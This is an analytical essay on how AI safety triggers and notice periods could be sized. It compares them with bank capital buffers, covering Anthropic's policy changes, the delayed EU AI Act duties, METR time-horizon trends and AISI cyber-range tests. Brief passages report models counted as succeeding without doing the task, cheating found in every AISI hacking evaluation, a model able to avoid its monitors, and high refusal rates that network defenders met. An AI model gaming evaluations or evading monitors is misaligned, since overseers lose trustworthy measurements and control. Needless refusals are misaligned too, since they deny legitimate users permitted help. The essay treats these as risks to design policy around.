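Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

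Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had become less favourable to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements at higher levels by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) emphasises competition most, arguing that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. It adds that this had not yet happened.

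The evidence on biological risk is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time it ends. Bank regulators wait about two quarters for credit figures, and the credit cycle moves only a little in that time. The same delay could leave an AI regulator assessing a model that its developer has already replaced.

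Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before it was sure that any model had passed the threshold, and found the burden reasonable. This is the opposite of the inaction bias that some economists see in bank regulators. But Anthropic retreated at the higher levels, where the safeguards would be much harder to build. European authorities similarly raised the buffer mostly in small steps that banks could easily afford.

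Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has largely replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The new policy has kept changing, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The Basel thresholds, by contrast, have stayed the same since 2010, although authorities often ignore the result.

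The deeper difference is that in banking a public authority sets the buffer rate and banks must comply, while under a voluntary AI policy the developer writes the rule, judges whether its model has met the condition and can revise the consequence. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and requires outside review in some circumstances, which resembles the banking authorities' duty to explain their decisions. But an explanation can only expose a weak decision, so someone other than the developer needs the power to overrule it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include required testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

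Deadlines set in law can also be postponed. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gave companies until 2 August 2026 to prepare for its duties on many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Six days before that deadline, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also delayed duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

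When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its main stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission first wanted the duties to apply six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or 12 months after for regulated products, with a final deadline in either case. The amendment sets fixed start dates instead.

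British officials withdrew buffer increases in 2016 and 2020 because a shock had changed the economy. The EU postponed its AI duties largely because public bodies had not finished their own preparations. A regulator can reduce the risk of such a delay by writing the standard before the notice period starts. Basel did this, and banks knew how to calculate and raise capital long before any authority activated the buffer.

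For the most demanding AI safeguards, nobody can write such a standard yet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the security needed to protect models from theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible". A bank that is short of capital can meet its requirement by selling shares at a low price or shrinking, but a developer cannot buy a safeguard that doesn't exist, however much notice it gets. An early trigger would therefore have to start a research programme, and the requirement could become binding only when the research succeeded. OpenAI's proposal deals with the same problem by halting progress at the limit until the safeguard is ready.

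### Reciprocity between competitors

Basel's reciprocity rule works because a loan has a borrower in a particular country, so supervisors know which country's rate applies. Governments could similarly require the same safeguards from every AI developer that serves their citizens.

This would not cover the models that developers use internally, which are Mehta's main concern. A model trained in one country can cause harm in another even if no one there has bought it, for example if someone steals it or it breaks into computers abroad. The country where the harm occurs then has no loan or customer to attach a requirement to.

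A country that acts alone also keeps more of the benefit than an AI developer does. Raising its buffer mainly protects its own borrowers and banks, so it has a reason to act even if other countries do nothing. A developer that tightens its safeguards protects everyone a little, including its competitors, but bears the whole burden itself. If five developers pose equal risks and one removes its own entirely, four fifths of the risk remains, and more if customers move to the others. Reciprocity in banking therefore removes a disadvantage from a policy that is already worth having, while much of the value of an AI policy depends on others joining.

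Anthropic's policy contains a private version of reciprocity. Certain commitments apply only where the company can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. This protects Anthropic from having to act alone, but if every developer waited for that confidence, none would start. Basel avoids the problem by making reciprocity mandatory for buffer rates up to 2.5%, so a country knows in advance that others will reciprocate.

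A common rule is possible. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman says developers agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices. Mehta thinks it would help a lot if the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction agreed on a baseline. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* is more sceptical that all the leading developers can agree on how to slow down. Developers should find it easier to agree on safeguards that impose little burden, like the ones Anthropic introduced alone in 2025, than on a halt.

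### Does notice invite a rush?

A bank gains little by making extra loans just before a higher buffer takes effect, because the requirement covers all its risk-weighted assets, including loans made before the increase. Swiss banks raised their mortgage prices early for this reason.

AI rules can be written the same way, so that safeguards apply to every model in use from a certain date. This would remove the strong incentive developers have to rush out a model when existing models are exempt. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company with a system nearly ready could avoid the duties by releasing it before they begin.

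Caps on capability are harder to announce in advance. If developers learned that they could not train models below a certain loss after next June, each would want to finish its best model before then, and could keep improving it afterward through reinforcement learning. The notice period would therefore speed up the development that the cap was supposed to slow. Requiring developers to delete models already past the limit would remove the incentive to rush, but they would fight the rule hard, and nobody could be sure that all copies were gone.

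Mehta warns that developers may race to cross a capability milestone, or hide their progress, if stricter rules will follow, and proposes using trailing measures and raising requirements gradually. Rushing would bring stricter controls because a surge in capability raises the index, but the index covers the whole sector. If five developers are the same size and one increases its compute-at-risk by 10%, the total rises by only 2%, and all five face the tighter controls. The developer that rushed keeps the advantage and shares the penalty, although the requirements for its own model would also rise. An individual penalty for rapid increases would deter rushing better than a sector-wide index.

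### When capability does not fall back

Cutting the buffer in a crisis works because capital absorbs losses, but most AI safeguards prevent harm instead. If someone uses a model to attack hospitals, switching off monitoring of that model would make things worse.

Mehta's idea of relaxing controls in calm periods resembles the gradual reduction of a bank buffer when risks fade without a crisis. But credit risk fades because borrowers repay their debts or default, while an AI model keeps its capabilities when progress slows. The model can still become less dangerous if the world around it changes, for example if companies fix the software flaws it can exploit, and weaker safeguards may then be enough. The authority should therefore base its decision on how well people are protected, which a measure of the speed of progress doesn't capture.

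An immediate cut does make sense after a false alarm. If better tests show that a model lacks the dangerous ability, there is no reason to keep the safeguards in place for another year. The authority would need stronger evidence than a drop in the indicator, because the developer may have found a way to make its figures look better.

Emergency reserves are a closer match to bank capital. A rule could require developers to set aside engineers and computing power for containing incidents, and let them use these up during an incident without breaking the rule. As with bank buffers, the authority would have to say how soon it expected developers to rebuild the reserves. Otherwise a developer might hold back its reserves during an incident for fear of a penalty.

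Suddenly releasing a cap on AI capability could be dangerous. Larsen and colleagues explain that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force, even if they couldn't use them to train stronger models. When the cap was lifted, or when one company broke it, capabilities could jump to nearly the level they would have reached without it. A thief could also take the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict the build-up of unused methods, and they see lifting the cap gradually as one way to avoid the jump. They still think the delay could be worthwhile if the time gained matters more than the faster progress afterwards.

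The buffer rises slowly and falls quickly, but a cap on AI capability would need to start quickly and end gradually. Advance notice of a cap encourages developers to rush ahead before it applies, and lifting it all at once allows a sudden jump in capability.

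## How would an AI trigger with a notice period have to be sized?

Advance notice can work for AI safeguards that developers already know how to build, provided the trigger fires early enough. How early depends on how fast AI ability grows. If the safeguards become binding 18 months after the trigger fires, then at recent growth rates the trigger has to be set at about one twentieth of the dangerous level.

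### The sizing formula

Let $D$ be the level of ability for which the safeguards must be ready. Measured ability doubles every $d$ months, and $T$ months pass between a model reaching the trigger and the safeguards becoming binding. Ability doubles $T/d$ times in that period, so the safeguards arrive in time only if

$$\text{trigger}\le D\times 2^{-T/d}$$

As in the lead-time sum for banks, $T$ covers measuring, deciding, notice and any extra building time. Eighteen months could be a year's notice plus six months for the rest. Those six months may be needed, even though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the minimum for one evaluation at a week or two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, warns of significant gaps between starting a measurement and publishing it, and it skips some models entirely. If an authority tests once a quarter, a model can pass the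 trigger almost three months before anyone notices. A public consultation like the Federal Reserve's would add at least another month.

The table gives the highest safe trigger as a share of the danger level.

| Doubling time | $T$ = 18 months | $T$ = 9 months | $T$ = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 21% | 46% | 77% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 35% | 71% |
| 4.7 months | 7% | 27% | 64% |
| 4.2 months | 5% | 23% | 61% |
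| 4 months | 4% | 21% | 59% |

With an 18-month delay, the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the danger level if ability doubles every six months, and at about one twenty-third if it doubles every four months. Cutting the delay to nine months at the faster rate raises the trigger to about one fifth.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a human expert 160 hours, about a month of work. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, an authority that needs 18 months of lead time must act when models can do seven-hour tasks. One that needs nine months can wait until they can do 34-hour tasks.

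### How fast does ability grow?

METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure reflects how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works on them.

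Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models released after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (4.2 months), with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. This moderate uncertainty has a large effect on the trigger because the doubling time $d$ is in the exponent. With an 18-month delay, the trigger would have to be set at 1/19 of the danger level if capabilities double every 129 days, 1/11 if they double every 158 days, and 1/38 if they double every 104 days.

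*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A doubling time of about four months therefore fits abilities that a computer can check, but may be too short for the rest.

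Hacking is one of the checkable abilities, since an attack either succeeds or fails. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

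### If growth is uneven

The formula assumes that the authority knows $d$ and that it stays constant. If the real doubling time turns out differently, the lead time becomes

$$\text{lead time}=d_{\text{real}}\times\log_2\frac{D}{\text{trigger}}$$

An authority that needed 18 months' notice and relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate would have set its trigger at about a fifth of the danger level. That calibration would have been out of date after one quarter, because under the February estimate the same trigger gives less than 11 months' notice.

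If the authority assumes six months and the truth is four, the trigger gives 12 months' lead time instead of 18, and models are dangerous for half a year before the safeguards take effect. If it assumes four and the truth is six, the safeguards take effect nine months early, and developers pay for protection that nobody needs yet, the AI counterpart of a false alarm. Which error is worse depends on the harm, but if the harm is severe, it makes sense to assume fast growth.

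The horizon also grows unevenly. METR added GPT-5 to its list in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, in February 2026. Between those two models the horizon doubled about every 2.7 months. At that pace, an 18-month delay would require a trigger at about one hundredth of the danger level. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours before correcting a mistake. Still, a notice period covers only a few model releases, so an authority cannot count on growth staying at the average rate during it.

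A more serious problem is that AI may be shortening its own doubling time. METR's study of Anthropic, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The comparison is for overall capability, so it does not translate directly into time horizons.

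Even gradual acceleration lowers the required trigger. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Ability then doubles 5.7 times in 18 months instead of 4.5, so the trigger has to be 1/51 of the danger level instead of 1/23. If the doubling time immediately fell to two months, the trigger would have to be 1/512 of the danger level. In the example with 160-hour tasks, that means acting when models can do 19-minute tasks, a level they passed long ago.

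If existing models already exceed the calculated trigger, the authority should start the notice period immediately, shorten it, or require developers to hold back stronger models until the safeguards are ready.

### If nobody knows the danger level

An authority can measure a doubling time, but $D$ is a judgement about harm. If models become dangerous at a quarter of the level the authority assumed, they do so two doublings earlier. That shortens the lead time by eight months when ability doubles every four months, and by 16 months when it doubles every eight. To be safe against an error of that size, the authority would have to reduce the trigger by a further factor of four, from 1/23 to about 1/90.

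Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that "one eighth of the danger level" has no clear meaning as a statement about AI ability, because ability has no scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement. The timing formula can survive part of this objection, because it needs only a measure that rises predictably enough for the authority to work out what the reading will be $T$ months before it reaches $D$. One eighth is then a point on the chart, and doesn't imply that a model at that point is an eighth as dangerous. But the objection still applies to $D$ itself, because a steady rise on the chart can hide a sudden change in what a model can do to the world.

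The choice between test tasks and real work matters about as much as the whole notice period. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the danger level refers to real work but the authority measures it with a benchmark, its safeguards could take effect more than a year and a half early. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

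This argument is strong for messy work like research but weaker for hacking, where the goal is clear and an attacker can try many times.

Testing methods add further errors. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert, presumably because in many of them the model had got the score without doing the task. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and found that raising the limit on computing power changes both measured ability and its apparent growth rate. An authority would therefore have to fix the test conditions in advance, or a change in that limit could set off the trigger.

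An early trigger can be easier to measure than the danger level. In the example with 160-hour tasks, METR's earlier tests could have measured the seven-hour trigger quite well, but not the danger level.

### A test case: hacking in 2026

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

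OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI meanwhile built harder ranges, spending five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which it designed with the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

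Suppose an authority had treated the April result as its trigger and decided the same day to require stricter safeguards, with 12 months' notice.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Notice remaining |
|---|---|---|
| April | First model completes The Last Ones | 12 months |
| Early August | OpenAI cannot rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra | About 8 months |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | About 5 months |
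| 1 December | AISI publishes the result | More than 4 months |

The safeguards would have become binding in April 2027. With six months' notice, they would have applied in October 2026, before the November test but after OpenAI's own warning. To allow 18 months in total before November 2026, the authority would have had to act in May 2025, almost a year before any model completed even the easy range.

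Counting partial progress would have added little notice. The best model before Mythos Preview was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. A trigger set at half of the steps would have fired when that model appeared in February 2026, only two months before Mythos Preview. An 18-month lead time would have required a much easier test.

The conditions behind the November result favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' safeguards against hacking were off, so the result does not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It concludes that the test does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

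In other ways the test was demanding. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberate route in for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose security design had been reviewed, and Constantin names the National Cyber Security Centre as the reviewer. The absence of safeguards also matters less for sizing a trigger than for judging current risk, because the authority wants to know when a model could do harm if its safeguards failed or a thief removed them.

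It is unclear whether the danger level had arrived by November. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. AISI thought its results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported more mixed results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of hard ones, up from 17%, but neither model solved any in the top category. If success in that category is the real danger level, safeguards that bind in April 2027 might still be in time.

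A second deadline comes when open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Developers can monitor or restrict a model that runs on their own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that this gap may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

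If the gap holds, hospitals and other possible victims have four to seven months longer to prepare than the leading developers. With an 18-month delay and ability doubling every four months, the trigger for hospitals and other possible victims to prepare could be set at 1/11 to 1/7 of the danger level, compared with 1/23 for the developers' safeguards.

### Design options and their costs

A notice period is less of a problem if some protection is already in place before the authority uses the trigger. Bank authorities now often hold the buffer above zero in ordinary times, and developers could keep safeguards stronger than their current models need. Safeguards adequate for four times today's ability would cover two doublings, or eight months if ability doubles every four months. A standing bank buffer can stay at 2%, but developers would lose their margin as ability rises unless they kept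 strengthening the safeguards. The trigger would then add whatever protection the standing safeguards do not provide.

Legitimate users bear part of the burden of standing safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many network defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by giving defenders it had vetted a less restricted model. Such exceptions reduce the burden, but they require vetting, and each one is another way for a dangerous capability to reach the wrong person.

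The notice period should depend on how long the safeguard takes to build. Suppose stricter monitoring takes two months to build, a more secure data centre takes 15, and measuring and deciding takes three months in both cases. If ability doubles every four months, monitoring needs a trigger at 42% of the danger level, and the data centre needs one at 4%. A single 12-month notice period would give developers ten months more than they need for monitoring and three months too few for the data centre.

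To set separate notice periods, the authority has to know how long each safeguard takes to build, and it would get most of that information from developers, who have reason to exaggerate. It could check their figures against the fastest developer's record. That would be hard on weaker firms, just as short notice is hard on banks with little spare capital. But setting the period for the slowest developer would make the public wait longer for the fastest one's safeguards too.

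EU and British banking law allows shorter notice in exceptional circumstances. For AI, the authority could define those circumstances in advance, such as a new model that is four times as capable as the last one on a standard test. The immediate tightening that Mehta proposes at declared danger levels would be one such exception. At current growth rates, such exceptions could easily become normal, and developers would have to plan as though the ordinary notice period did not exist.

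The Basel Committee worried that banks would treat the buffer as a permanent minimum if it could rise suddenly. The same reaction from AI developers would be mostly welcome, because those who feared short notice would prepare early.

Graded steps spread the burden and reduce the harm from a single wrong reading. The authority could require light measures first and add stronger ones with each doubling of ability. But the last step must still come $T$ months before danger, so the earlier steps must come even sooner. In the example with 160-hour tasks, an 18-month delay puts the final step at seven-hour tasks. If the first step comes two doublings earlier, it must fire at under two hours, before GPT-5. The upper threshold caused the same difficulty in Britain before 2007, when the guide reached its maximum too late.

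Graded steps also need a graded measure. On the Zero Energy range, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to a perfect record with GPT-6 Astra. A trigger based on that range alone would have gone from inactive to its highest level in a single step. Irregular's separate success rates for easy, medium and hard challenges would have given an authority a more gradual measure.

Officials also need a reason to act. They could be required to publish a guide, a formula that turns test results into suggested safeguards, and to explain any decision not to follow it. Bank regulators have the same duty to explain, but it has not made them follow the buffer guide. The suggested safeguards could therefore take effect by default, although any errors in the test results would then carry over into the safeguards.

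The Basel Committee recommends quarterly decisions on the buffer, partly because banks need up to a year's notice and frequent decisions make it less likely that the buffer comes too late. A quarter is short in a credit cycle of 15 to 20 years, but if AI ability doubles every four months, it grows by 68% between quarterly meetings. An AI authority would do better to review each important model when its test results arrive and decide within a fixed limit of a few weeks.

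Finally, a planned review during the notice period would let officials correct a false alarm. Suppose a trigger is set at 1/23 of the danger level, assuming that ability doubles every four months. Six months after the trigger fires, ability should have grown by a factor of 2.8. If it has grown by a factor of only 1.4, the real doubling time is about a year. At that rate, ability would take another four years to reach the danger level, so officials could extend the notice period or withdraw the requirement.

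Developers might wait for the review before building anything expensive, a risk that Britain's cancelled buffer increases also carried. Requiring developers to spend money on the slowest parts first would reduce this risk, though a false alarm would waste some of that money.

### How current practice compares

Leading developers' own rules mostly set conditions for release instead of notice periods. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it delayed the model and expanded its testing of safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that the Critical classification requires additional safeguards before release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

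This arrangement needs no forecast of growth, because the developer decides when to release the model and can wait until the safeguards are ready. The developer also gains some margin for error by acting when it cannot rule out that the model has reached the danger level, rather than waiting for proof. But the developer bears the burden of waiting, and its competitors may not wait. A release condition also doesn't prevent someone from stealing the model before release, so security against theft needs an earlier trigger.

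Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers expected progress as well as observed progress, so the company can act before an acceleration shows up in its data. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thought the company had already crossed it.

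That disagreement shows how much a vague condition can delay the decision. It is also awkward to start preparing only once progress has doubled in speed, because every other trigger then gives half as much lead time as before. A trigger at 1/23 of the danger level, for example, would give nine months instead of 18.

Google DeepMind came closer to the sizing formula in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). It aimed to test models whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, and to give its early-warning tests a safety buffer large enough to cover the time between rounds. A regulator would also have to add time for deciding and for building.

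Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have already built. They also agree to include a safety margin for improvements after testing. These come close to estimates of $d$ and of the error in $D$. Developers make both estimates themselves, and the code sets no fixed notice period based on them.

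New York's RAISE Act gives developers notice by setting a start date. From 1 January 2027, those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A start date lets companies prepare and can't give a false reading. But the requirements don't start earlier if a more capable model appears, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong.

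OpenAI has done the most to shorten $T$. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The trigger could be set almost at the danger level if those 35 seconds were the whole delay, but $T$ also includes the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to give the order. A model that is good at avoiding its monitors can make that time much longer. The order also works only on OpenAI's own systems and cannot stop a stolen copy, so security against theft still has to be in place before the model is worth stealing.
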